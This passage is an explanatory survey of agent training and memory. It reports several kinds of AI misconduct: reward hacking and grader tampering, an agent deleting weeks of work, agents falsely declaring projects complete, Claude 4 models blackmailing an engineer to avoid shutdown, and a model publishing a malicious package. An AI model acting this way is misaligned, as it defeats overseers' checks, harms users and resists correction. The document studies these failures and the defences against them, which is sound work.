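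Ivison and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write their environments. For each one, software picked a random combination of features, including the subject, the skills involved, the number of commands and the type of user, and Gemini then wrote the instruction, files and tests. Some tasks came with an image, a recording or a compiled program that the model doing the task had to examine with command-line tools. The final collection has 13,565 environments, spread almost evenly over nine subject areas. In earlier collections of terminal tasks, a single area made up between 34% and 95% of the total.

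The tasks also have to suit the model's ability, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. Gemini 3 Flash solved 49% of a sample of these tasks at the first attempt, compared with 92% for an earlier collection called Endless Terminals. When the researchers trained on the easier collection, they eventually had to run up to seven times the minimum number of attempts to fill a batch, because in too many groups every attempt succeeded. With their own tasks, every attempt failed in roughly 40% of groups.

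They trained Qwen models of four sizes and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and an easier set called Terminal-Bench Lite:

| Parameters | Lite, before | Lite, after | 2.1, before | 2.1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 7.1% | 18.2% | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| 4 billion | 33.6% | 54.3% | 15.5% | 24.6% |
| 9 billion | 49.4% | 65.6% | 20.5% | 29.6% |
| 27 billion | 74.2% | 77.4% | 43.6% | 43.9% |

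On the older Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 33%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The largest model started from a newer, stronger version of Qwen and gained almost nothing on the harder test.

The advantage over other collections was small. After training on Endless Terminals, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 28.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, only 1.2 points lower, a difference smaller than the standard errors. The model improved even when trained on 3,100 tasks it had written itself, scoring 62.0% on the Lite test and 27.3% on version 2.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that writing a task can be easier than solving it, as with a sudoku.

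Some of what the model learned carried over to other tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.2% to 55.3%. Its score on AIME maths problems, with a terminal available both before and after training, rose from 72.2% to 93.3%. Unlike the original model, the trained model used the terminal to help with geometry problems.

Developers often fine-tune a model on successful trajectories before reinforcement learning begins. *T1* (2026) reports that this fine-tuning added 5.6 points on terminal tasks and reinforcement learning added a further 14.6. However, Ivison and colleagues found that fine-tuning on existing demonstration datasets raised an older Qwen model's score by as much as 9 points but lowered Qwen 3.5's by as much as 10. They suspect that the newer model was already too good to benefit.

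Commercial models practise on a wider range of tasks. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), NVIDIA used to train on different kinds of task in separate stages, but it trained the Nemotron 3 family on maths, programming, search, chat and general tool use at the same time. The family includes the large model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Scores on many benchmarks rose steadily during the training of the smallest model, Nano. Mixing the tasks also makes the model less likely to lose one skill while it practises another.

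### Deciding which actions deserve the credit

A single reward at the end gives very little information about 30 separate steps. If an agent deletes a settings file at step 4, restores it at step 20 and passes the tests, training makes the deletion and the repair equally more likely. Such errors should even out over many attempts, as they do for detours in a maths solution, but slowly. Suppose a useful habit raises the chance of success from 25% to 30%, and half of 32 attempts show it. The difference in success rate between the two halves will vary by about 16 percentage points by chance, so the 5-point benefit is too small to detect in a single group of attempts.

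Each tool call also combines several decisions. If a model chooses the right tool but gets a file name wrong, training penalizes both the tool choice and the file name. *Harness-RL* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of standard GRPO, which gives every token in an attempt the same advantage.

When several agents work on one task, any of them could be responsible for a failure. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a main agent that divides a job among sub-agents. Training updates the main agent's weights and leaves the sub-agents' weights fixed. The sub-agents' replies then work much like tool results, which the main agent has to use but isn't rewarded for writing.

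Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, learned partly from denser feedback, with a reward for every token. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer's newsletter article on the model's technical report, explains that the company first used reinforcement learning to make nine versions of the model, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort. A final model then made its own attempts, and the reward for each token depended on how likely the matching version would have been to write it. This method still requires slower reinforcement learning to train the nine versions first.

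### Episodes of very different lengths

One attempt may finish in two minutes while another spends an hour installing software. If every update waits for the slowest attempt, expensive chips sit idle. Discarding slow attempts would save time, but the model would train less on long tasks.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one compromise. NVIDIA trained the model on most tasks together but put software engineering in a separate stage, because those attempts took much longer and needed more context. Another approach is asynchronous training, in which some chips generate attempts continuously while others update the weights. Ivison and colleagues used six groups of chips for generation and two for training. But the weights may change before an attempt finishes, so the model is partly trained on the choices of an older version.

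Kimi K3 could work with up to a million tokens of context, which made the differences in length between attempts extreme. Moonshot paused the unfinished attempts once a set share had finished, and resumed them after the next model update. A single attempt could contain text from several versions of the model, so Moonshot used a penalty on each token to limit the harm from mixing them.

Pausing an attempt also means pausing its computer. Each Kimi K3 sandbox was a small virtual machine that took 133 milliseconds to save and 49 to resume, according to codepointer. A paused sandbox used no processor time or memory, which saved a lot because the model's own computation can take up about 98% of a sandbox's lifetime. Moonshot chose virtual machines after agents had crashed or frozen the operating system that ordinary containers share. It created 51,219,741 sandboxes for training and evaluation.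 *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the resulting model as having 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active for each token. Other developers also need many sandboxes, and *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that can run tens of thousands at once.

Slow or unreliable sandboxes can also corrupt the reward. If a slow download makes an attempt run out of time, a good solution scores 0. Ivison and colleagues often had training runs that collapsed after 300 steps. To their surprise, reducing such noise could be enough to keep a run stable for 1,000 steps.

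### When two programs disagree about a probability

Developers usually generate attempts with one program, designed for speed, and update the weights with another. Both use the same weights, but they may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Suppose the generating program gives a rare token a probability of 0.2% and the training program gives it 0.1%. The ratio ρ is then 0.5 even though the weights haven't changed, and the update treats the token as if training had already halved its probability. Such errors can occur at many points in a trajectory of 60,000 tokens.

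Ivison and colleagues reduced the mismatch by calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit numbers, which are more precise than the usual 16-bit numbers. Their training algorithm, a variant of GRPO called DPPO, skips tokens for which the two programs' results differ too much. Larger groups of attempts also helped prevent collapses.

A related error comes from converting tokens to text and back. A model might write "unhappy" as the two tokens "un" and "happy", while the training program, given only the text, might convert it to one token. Training would then reward a token that the model never produced. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by recording the original tokens. Its system places a program between the harness and the model to log every request and reply, so it can train a model through an unmodified commercial harness.

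Polar then rebuilds the trajectory from these separate requests. Each request normally repeats the whole conversation so far, so Polar joins a request to the previous one when it begins with exactly the same tokens. It starts a new sequence when the harness has summarised old context or called a sub-agent. In one test, joining requests reduced the number of training updates from 1,185 to 218 and the time from 190 minutes to 35.

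### Learning a particular harness

Xu and colleagues used Polar to train the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model separately in four coding harnesses. Each run made 16 attempts at each of 293 programming tasks. They then tested each trained model on SWE-bench Verified, in the harness it had practised with:

| Harness | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
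| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

Before training, the model could already fix about a third of the bugs when run in Qwen Code, but it could hardly operate Codex, whose tools and way of submitting changes were unfamiliar. After training, it still did worse in Codex than the untrained model had done in Qwen Code, so most of the 22.6-point gain in Codex probably came from learning to use the harness, and little from better programming ability. The gain in Qwen Code was only three of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which could easily be chance.

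Ivison and colleagues tested whether skills learned in one harness help in another, which the experiment above did not. Their 9-billion-parameter model gained 16.2 points on Terminal-Bench Lite in the harness used for training, and between 8.2 and 13.7 points in three others. At least half of the improvement carried over to each, so the model had learned more than how to use one harness.

*ClawGym II* (2026) still warns that training in a single harness can make a model depend on that harness's tools and way of managing context. To prevent this, it tests mixing attempts from two harnesses in the same training run. GRPO compares each attempt only with others at the same task in the same harness, because otherwise an ordinary attempt in the easier harness would look better than a skilful one in the harder harness. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* instead gives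 the model the same task in a different harness at successive training steps.

Specialisation can also be deliberate. The Laguna models were trained with reinforcement learning in the harness that customers use, so customers benefit from any habits the models learn that are specific to it. Their earlier fine-tuning included 1.3 billion tokens of trajectories from other harnesses to keep them adaptable.

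### Gaming the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check. If the task is to write a program that sorts any list, but the test uses only one list, a program that simply prints that list in sorted order gets full reward. This is called reward hacking. It resembles the over-optimisation of reward models, except that the fault is in a test rather than in an estimate of human preferences.

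Weak tests are common in synthetic environments. When Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review their tasks, it flagged 76.4% as having tests too weak to require a correct solution. In 10.9%, the answer was in files the model being trained could read. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the faulty tasks, and the researchers dropped those it couldn't repair. The model scored 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite after training on the repaired collection, compared with 59.8% after training on the original. It had scored 49.4% before this training, so even the flawed tasks helped considerably. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the difference between the two collections' scores was only 2.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

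Moonshot assumed that Kimi K3 would cheat, so it designed the model's rewards to penalise cheating, though such penalties work only against tricks that the developers have thought of. In one set of tasks, the model had to write fast programs for graphics chips, and the grader compared their speed and correctness with an expert's work. The grader penalised programs that reused stored results for earlier inputs, replayed a recorded series of operations or saved time by calculating less precisely. In tasks that involved making a website, the model earned nothing if the site failed to build or if it had faked the result.

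Separating the grader from the agent protects against more kinds of cheating. Polar copies the agent's final code changes into a clean environment before running the tests, so an agent gains nothing by tampering with test programs in its own container. Kimi K3's sandboxes could also create disposable copies of themselves for grading, so the grader couldn't alter the original.

Gaming can also result from the way training distributes a reward. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues treated every request to the model as a separate training example and gave each one the reward for the whole session. They observed significant reward hacking and attributed it to poor credit assignment. A plausible reason is that a successful session with 100 requests then counts ten times as much as one with 10, whether or not the extra requests were useful.

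Stricter tests can also reject correct solutions. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified required a function name that the task description didn't include. In training, such a test would give a reward of 0 to correct solutions that used another name, and push the model away from them. Even an accurate test usually checks only the final state. The agent that deleted weeks of experimental work to free disk space would have earned the full reward, because its program built correctly.

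### Whether good conduct carries over from chat

Outcome tests don't reward honesty or restraint along the way, so models have to learn these from other training. Until 2025, Anthropic did that training almost entirely on chat. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why this wasn't enough for agents. In fictional dilemmas where they had tools and a goal to protect, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

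The researchers concluded that this behaviour came from a gap in the safety training rather than from encouragement by other parts of the training. In situations the safety training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

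To reduce misconduct, researchers first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in dilemmas very similar to those used to test it. Its average rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

Training on ordinary conversations then produced the same improvement with 1/28 as much data. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, without using tools or facing the dilemma itself. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how it should behave. When the researchers skipped this revision, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

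The advice data also did best in a separate automated audit of a wider range of situations, while training on dilemmas that resembled the test barely improved results on that audit. Anthropic had used such dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never committed blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore score well on a test after training on similar dilemmas and still misbehave in other situations.

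Fine-tuning on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. Adding tool definitions to chat-based safety training substantially reduced misconduct, even though the tools weren't useful for the requests. The model may have learned that its usual standards still apply when tools are present. The improvements from documents and better examples persisted through later reinforcement learning.

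Good conduct can therefore carry over from chat to tool use, but ordinary chat training didn't achieve this reliably. The experiments used older models because the training data of newer ones could have included descriptions of the test, and most of the measurements came from invented scenarios. Anthropic had been using its improved safety training since Opus 4.5, but in the security tests of 2026 a later model, Mythos 5, still published a malicious package and explained away the evidence that its targets were real.

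## Managing context and memory on long tasks

Training inside the loop changes a model's weights, but the weights stay fixed once people start using the model. Anything an agent learns about its task after that has to be in the context window, or in storage that software can copy into the window. Otherwise the agent can repeat a mistake, as in an example from UT Austin lecture slides. An agent proposed a line of code that fails on Windows, and the user needed 40 minutes to get the problem fixed. Two days later, in a new session with an empty context, the agent wrote the same line in the same project.

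### How quickly a context fills

Suppose an agent's instructions and tool schemas take 10,000 tokens, and each round adds 500 tokens of reasoning and tool calls plus 4,500 tokens of results, about the length of a 450-line file. A 128,000-token window overflows in round 24, and a million-token window in round 199. A single command that prints a long log can use as much space as 20 ordinary rounds.

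The cost rises faster than the context because the harness resends the whole context every round. Over 50 rounds, the model in this example receives 6.6 million tokens, although the context never exceeds 260,000. Over 100 rounds, it receives almost 26 million. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation for one of its leading 2026 models, lists $10 per million input tokens, so the input for the first 50 rounds would cost $66. Reusing earlier computation reduces this to about $10, because OpenAI charges a tenth of the price for input it has already processed and stored. OpenAI doubles its input prices for prompts above 272,000 tokens.

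### Larger windows

Developers have made windows about 500 times as large since GPT-3:

| Model | Year | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2,048 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 8,192 |
| Claude 2 | 2023 | 100,000 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | 128,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 1,050,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 1,000,000 |

The 2023 sizes come from *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), and the size for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from LLM Reference's *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic*. GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input, which leaves 128,000 for its reasoning and answer.

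A model also uses a long context less accurately than a short one, an effect that developers call context rot. In 2025, the database company Chroma tested 18 leading models and found that performance declined as the input grew, long before the window was full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) offers two explanations. A transformer relates every token to every other, so doubling the length of the context quadruples the number of pairs. Long texts are rarer than short ones in training data, so models get less practice with them. Models also recall facts from the middle of a long context less reliably than facts near either end.

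A 2026 benchmark called MemoryArena tests this in practical work, such as web tasks in which later steps depend on what the agent learned in earlier sessions. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey, reports that task completion fell from over 80% to about 45% when an agent that relied only on a long context replaced one that managed its memory. The agents also differed in how they chose what to read, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context length. But it suggests that an agent with a larger context window still needs to choose what to read.

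### Truncation and compaction

The simplest way to make room is truncation, which drops the oldest messages. Harnesses usually keep the standing instructions, but a correction the user made in round 3 is lost when that round is dropped. Truncation can also shorten documents so that more of them fit. Packer and colleagues found that cutting more from each document made GPT-4's answers worse.

A gentler version removes only old tool results and leaves the model's reasoning in place. In the example above, keeping only the ten latest results would reduce the context after 100 rounds from 510,000 tokens to 105,000. Anthropic considers this one of the safest ways to save space, because an agent rarely needs the raw text of an old result. If it does need one, it can usually open the file again, but it can't repeat a test on code that has since changed.

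Compaction replaces old text with a summary. When the context of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, nears its limit, the harness prompts the model to summarize the message history and keep design decisions, unsolved bugs and implementation details. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

Compaction loses whatever the summary leaves out, and the model has to write the summary before anyone knows which details will matter. Repeated compaction makes this worse, because each new summary is based partly on the last. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it has a 59% chance of surviving five and a 35% chance of surviving ten. Du gives the example of an instruction never to call the production database directly. It appears only once in hundreds of messages, so it looks unimportant and the summary may omit it. The agent may then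 call the database directly.

Anthropic advises developers to test their summary prompts on records of difficult tasks, first making sure that the summary captures everything relevant and then cutting what is superfluous. A harness can also keep the full record outside the context window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that stores every event of a session in a permanent log. The harness can fetch any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action, so a bad summary no longer destroys information, although the model still has to detect that something is missing.

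### Notes

An agent can also write notes to a file and read them after the original information has left its context window. Anthropic observed this when Claude played Pokémon. The model kept a running count of its Pokémon training over thousands of steps, mapped the places it had explored, and recorded which attacks worked against which opponents. After its context was cleared, it read the notes and continued training sessions that lasted hours.

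Notes preserve only what the model wrote down, and they can become outdated. Their usefulness also depends on how well the model writes and uses them. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, in tests with the card game Slay the Spire, access to stored files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's.

### Retrieval and Generative Agents

Once an agent has thousands of notes, it can't read them all in every session. Retrieval selects a few that seem useful and copies them into the context. *Generative Agents* (2023) introduced an influential way to choose. Its researchers simulated a village of 25 characters, each run by a GPT-3.5 model with a time-stamped list of everything the character had observed. Software gave every memory a score:

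score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the memory was last used, so it halves in about six game days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when it stores the memory. For relevance, software converts the memory and the current situation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and measures how closely the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. The software then rescales each value to run from 0 to 1 across all of the character's memories. The researchers set all three weights (α) to 1.

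Suppose a character is planning Valentine's Day. Across all its memories, recency ranges from 0.70 to 1, importance from 1 to 10, and relevance from 0.10 to 0.90. The comparison below shows two of the memories, with the rescaled value after each arrow. The model gave the importance ratings, and the other numbers are made up.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
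| Cleaning up the room, 1 hour ago | 0.995 → 0.98 | 2 → 0.11 | 0.26 → 0.20 | 1.29 |
| Asking a crush on a date, 48 hours ago | 0.786 → 0.29 | 8 → 0.78 | 0.70 → 0.75 | 1.82 |

The older memory wins. Software puts the highest-scoring memories into the prompt until the available space runs out.

The characters also stored conclusions, which the researchers called reflections. Two or three times a day, the model wrote questions about its character's 100 latest memories, retrieved material on each question and recorded what it inferred. Without reflections, a character named Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbour he met most often, although they barely talked, but with reflections he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

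A hundred people ranked the characters' interview answers, and the researchers converted the rankings into a chess-style rating. The full system scored 29.89. Without reflections it scored 26.88, and without any stored memories it scored 21.21, slightly below the 22.95 for answers written by human crowdworkers. The test measured whether the answers were believable, not whether they were accurate, and it covered only two days of village life.

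An agent that relies on retrieval can't use a memory that the search fails to find. One character, Tom, retrieved his plan to discuss an election at a party but not the memory of being told about the party, so he was unsure whether it existed. A query's wording can also cause the search to miss the right record. If a user asks "Why did that crash?", the useful record may be an error log from two sessions ago that looks nothing like the question.

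*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use the scoring from *Generative Agents*. Coding agents often do without this scoring. Claude Code loads a short file of project guidance at the start, then searches file names and text for other material as needed. This takes more rounds than looking things up in a prepared index, but it avoids relying on an index that may be out of date.

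### MemGPT

Packer and colleagues put the model in charge of moving text in and out of its own window. They based MemGPT on the way an operating system moves data between a computer's main memory and its disk. It works in three steps:

1. When the context reaches about 70% of the window, software inserts a warning. The model can then call tools to save important facts, either in a small block of text that always stays in the window or in an outside archive.
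2. When the window is full, software removes messages worth about half the window and updates a running summary of everything removed so far.
3. The removed messages go into a database. The model can search it later and receives the results a page at a time, so that they don't flood the window.

With GPT-4's window of 8,192 tokens, the warning comes at about 5,700 tokens, and each clear-out frees about 4,100.

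To test recall, the researchers asked questions about details from five earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly when given only a summary of the conversations, and 92.5% with MemGPT, which could search the full text. GPT-4 Turbo rose from 35.3% to 93.4%, and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo from 38.7% to 66.9%. The experiment therefore shows that searching the original text works better than relying on a summary. It doesn't show that MemGPT works better than a long context, because the models without MemGPT never received the full conversations. These had about a dozen short messages each, so all five would have fitted easily into GPT-4 Turbo's window.

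Each search takes an extra round, and the model has to infer that a relevant message may exist before it will look for one. Du points out that a forgotten fact produces a worse answer but no error message. MemGPT later became Letta, a platform for building agents, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). MemGPT also let timers start the model without a user message, an early version of the mechanism behind persistent agents.

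### Voyager

An agent can store working programs as well as facts. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing code. For each task, the model wrote a program, ran it, and revised it after reading any errors. Once a second GPT-4 instance judged the task complete, software saved the program in a skill library, indexed by an embedding of its description. For each new task, software retrieved the five most relevant programs, and new programs could call old ones.

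The researchers also ran Voyager without the library. The table gives the average number of rounds of prompting it needed, with the number of successful runs out of three:

| Goal | With the library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 6 (3) | 7 (3) |
| Stone tool | 11 (3) | 9 (3) |
| Iron tool | 21 (3) | 29 (3) |
| Diamond tool | 102 (1) | never (0) |
| Diamond pickaxe, new world | 19 (3) | 36 (2) |
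| Golden sword, new world | 18 (3) | 30 (3) |
| Lava bucket, new world | 21 (3) | 27 (3) |
| Compass, new world | 18 (3) | 26 (3) |

The library made little difference at first, when it held few skills, and helped more on later goals. In the new world, Voyager started with no possessions but kept the skills it had already learned. The library also helped AutoGPT, which failed all 12 attempts at the new-world goals without the library and succeeded in four with it. Three runs per goal are too few for precise comparisons, especially for the diamond tool.

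Voyager reached milestones 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, which needed 92 rounds to make a wooden tool. Du's survey mistakenly reports this figure as how much slower Voyager was without its skill library.

The quality of a program library depends on how well programs are checked before they are saved. When Wang and colleagues removed the judge that did this checking, Voyager discovered 73% fewer items. A saved program also records the steps that worked but not the circumstances in which they worked. If a service changes its interface, every saved program that calls it may stop working.

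### Subagents

A subagent is a separate run of a model, with its own context, that works on part of a job for a main agent. Suppose a main agent needs to know how three competitors price their products. It assigns one competitor to each of three subagents. Each subagent reads 60,000 tokens of web pages and replies with a 1,500-token summary, so the main agent's context grows by 4,500 tokens instead of 180,000. Anthropic reports that its subagents often return 1,000 to 2,000 tokens after using tens of thousands.

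*Context Engineering*, an online guide, cites a 90.2% improvement over a single agent for Anthropic's multi-agent research system. Several agents can read far more in total than one can, so the gain may not come entirely from giving each agent its own context.

The main agent doesn't see anything a subagent leaves out of its summary, including signs that a source was unreliable. Subagents also can't see each other's work. If two of them write parts of the same program, one may store dates as text while the other writes code that expects numbers. For this reason, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, cautions against letting subagents make decisions. Research is easier to divide among subagents than programming, because two summaries can conflict without breaking anything.

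### Resuming a project over many sessions

Large projects can outlast any single context, so developers combine several of these methods. In 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described a system for building software over many sessions. In the first session, an agent turns the specification into a list of tasks. According to Public Notes' *TL;DR*, it also creates a setup script, a progress file and the first entry in the project's version history. Each later session builds one feature and leaves a record for the next.

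The design addresses two failures. Some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with the code half finished. Others saw that a lot had already been built and declared the whole project complete. A list of unfinished tasks makes the second mistake less likely, because the agent can check its conclusion against the list.

In March 2026, Anthropic described another problem, which it calls "context anxiety". Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, so the harness cleared the context completely and started a new agent with a handoff file. Anything missing from the file was lost. The behavior was largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic went back to automatic compaction without resets.

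Claude Code now also keeps notes without being asked. It saves information such as build commands and debugging lessons in a folder for each project, and loads the first 200 lines of an index file into every new session, according to DevTools Summary's *Claude Code Now Remembers What It Learns Across Sessions*. The lecture from UT Austin warns that these notes stay on one person's computer, so a colleague's agent can't read them. It recommends putting facts about a project in a shared file such as AGENTS.md, which is stored with the code. According to a post on CSDN, OpenAI's advice for its coding agent, Codex, is to keep plans and decisions in the project and give the agent a map to them instead of one enormous manual.

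### Testing memory

Early memory benchmarks mostly tested models with questions about past conversations. LoCoMo, from 2024, has conversations of up to 35 sessions and more than 300 turns, but each contains only 9,000 to 16,000 tokens, less than 2% of a million-token window. A current model can read a whole conversation at once, so a high score doesn't require outside memory.

MemoryArena is harder because the agent has to act on what it learned. Du reports that models with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo completed only 40–60% of MemoryArena's tasks. Du doesn't explain how this fits with the survey's score of over 80% for an agent with active memory, and the survey's error about Voyager is another reason to treat its figures with some caution. The general pattern is still plausible, because answering "What did the user say about flights?" is easier than noticing, while booking a hotel, that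 an earlier remark about flights affects the dates.

Another benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, tests whether a system can find facts, learn during use, understand long material, and forget what no longer applies. No system that Du reviewed does well at all four, and most do badly at forgetting. For example, an assistant that stores both an old and a new address may retrieve the old one, since both match the query equally well.

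### Plain files or a specialised memory system

Developers disagree about how much infrastructure an agent's memory needs. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, argues that a programmer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a single data file. In this view, large companies mostly add reliability, security and monitoring. Files are also practical because people can read and correct them, version history shows who changed what, and models already have plenty of practice with file commands.

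The case for specialised systems is that they handle scale and structure better than a folder of notes. A text search for "car" misses a note about a "vehicle", but an embedding search will probably find it. A database can list every failure of one service in the past week, a task that is slow and error-prone with notes. It can also record that a new address replaces the old one, and handle simultaneous writes from two agents.

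Some researchers go further and train the model to manage its memory. Agentic Memory, a 2026 system that Du describes, turns storing, retrieving, updating, summarising and discarding into tool calls and trains the model to use them with a form of GRPO. It beat the memory systems it was compared with on five benchmarks, and learned to summarise intermediate results before the context window was full. The training is expensive, and the model may learn from practice tasks to discard information that is important in real ones.

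For a single software project, files are probably enough, because the code itself records most of what the agent needs. A customer service agent with a million customers needs a database. The two can also be combined. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives the model a fixed set of memory commands and lets the developer choose whether to store the memories in files, a database or cloud storage.

### Notes or new weights

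All of these methods leave the model's weights unchanged. Continual learning instead keeps training the weights as the model is used. Knowledge in the weights takes up no space in the context, and the model doesn't have to search for it. Training can also teach skills that are hard to put into words. For example, training a small Qwen model in the Codex harness greatly improved its results there, and it isn't clear that a page of written advice would have helped as much.

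But updating the weights is a poor way to store individual facts, such as a user's birthday. Each new fact requires more training, which can damage what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It is also hard to find a fact in the weights to check or delete it. A company that serves millions of people with one model would need separate weight changes for each user, or risk mixing up their private information. Du concludes that, for these reasons, most agents in use rely on outside storage.

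Stored notes can also mislead an agent for a long time. If an agent wrongly notes that a service always fails, it may never call that service again and never get the result that would correct the note. Du suggests requiring each general conclusion to cite the events behind it, as the reflections in *Generative Agents* did. A person can then trace the mistake and delete one line. Correcting it would be much harder if it were spread across billions of model weights.

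## Persistent agents

A persistent agent has stored state that outlasts the session, and a timer or an outside event can start it when nobody has sent a message. Since its user may be asleep when it runs, it also needs standing permissions, which are rules set in advance about what it may do without asking. A coding agent that works all night on one request isn't persistent, because a person started it and its work ends with the request.

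The agent loop stays the same. Anthropic attributes the renewed interest in such agents partly to recent models' better judgement, including about when to check in with the user, and partly to falling costs. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5, about twice the 40% saving on ordinary work.

### One cycle

Anthropic's guide distinguishes a run, which is one stretch of work, from a session, which is the transcript of messages and tool calls that the run adds to. Suppose a small company has an agent that checks suppliers' invoices. One cycle could go like this:

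1. An invoice arrives at 2:10 a.m., and the mail service reports it as an event.
2. Software opens a session and puts the standing instructions, the stored notes on this supplier and the event into the context.
3. The agent loop runs. The model calls tools to open the invoice and the original order, and finds that the price is $40 too high.
4. The run saves a note that invoice 118 is on hold because of the price, and sends the supplier a question.
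5. The agent goes back to sleep. No model is running, so it uses no tokens.

The supplier's reply at 9:30 is a new event and starts another run. That run can use only the saved records. If the note recorded that the invoice was on hold but not why, the model would have to compare the documents again.

Anthropic lists five parts that make this cycle work: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Most of them come from ordinary software engineering, and they mainly prevent failures unrelated to the model's intelligence.

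### The event inbox and timers

Anthropic warns that if every source of events calls the agent directly, two events arriving together can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event. In the invoice example, the supplier might send the same invoice by email and through a web form. Two runs would start, both would find no record of a payment, and both would pay.

An event inbox is a list, stored in a database, that sits between the sources and the agent. A small program called a handler adds each event to the list, and a separate program, the worker, takes events from it and starts runs. The inbox records the status of each event, so an event whose run crashed stays in the list, marked as unfinished. The inbox can also recognise duplicates.

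The worker still has to avoid starting two runs on the same state. OpenClaw, an open-source persistent agent, allows only one active run per session, according to The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture*. By default, it combines messages that arrive during a run into one follow-up turn. It can also insert them into the current run between tool calls, which is useful when a message tells the agent to stop. This is hard to get right, and OpenClaw's release notes include one fix that applies a single limit on simultaneous scheduled jobs to every kind of trigger, and another for one-off jobs that collide when claiming a session.

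Timers let an agent act when nothing has happened. Without one, the invoice agent would wait forever for a supplier who never replied. The timer has to be saved in permanent storage, because a restart erases anything held only in memory. According to Cloudflare's documentation for its agent platform, schedules and stored data survive a restart, while in-memory timers don't.

If the software crashes in the middle of a scheduled job, it may have no record of how much of the job was done. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* explains that the Hermes agent's scheduler sets the time of the next run before it starts the current one, so a job that crashes the program can't start again at every restart. Each scheduled run happens at most once, and the scheduler logs a reason for any run it skips. Running at most once is the right choice for a payment, but running a nightly backup twice would be better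 than not running it at all.

### Memory, permissions and the outbox

The methods for compaction and retrieval in long tasks also work for persistent agents, but a persistent agent is less able to predict what information it will need. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains that the model has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. One remedy is "dreaming", a separate process that organises stored memories and corrects mistakes in them, using hindsight that the original run didn't have.

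Permissions have to cover situations that the user didn't foresee. If an agent running overnight must ask before every action, it will usually have to wait until morning, but if it never has to ask, a mistake may spread before the user wakes up. A sensible policy separates actions by how easily someone can undo them, so the invoice agent may read mail and draft replies at any hour but needs approval to pay an invoice.

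Passwords and access keys need similar care, because a persistent agent holds them for months. In June 2026, Anthropic added schedules and "vaults" for credentials to its hosted agent service (*New in Claude Managed Agents*). According to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026), the agents never see the keys in plain text. An attacker therefore can't trick the model into printing a key, but may still trick it into using the service the key unlocks.

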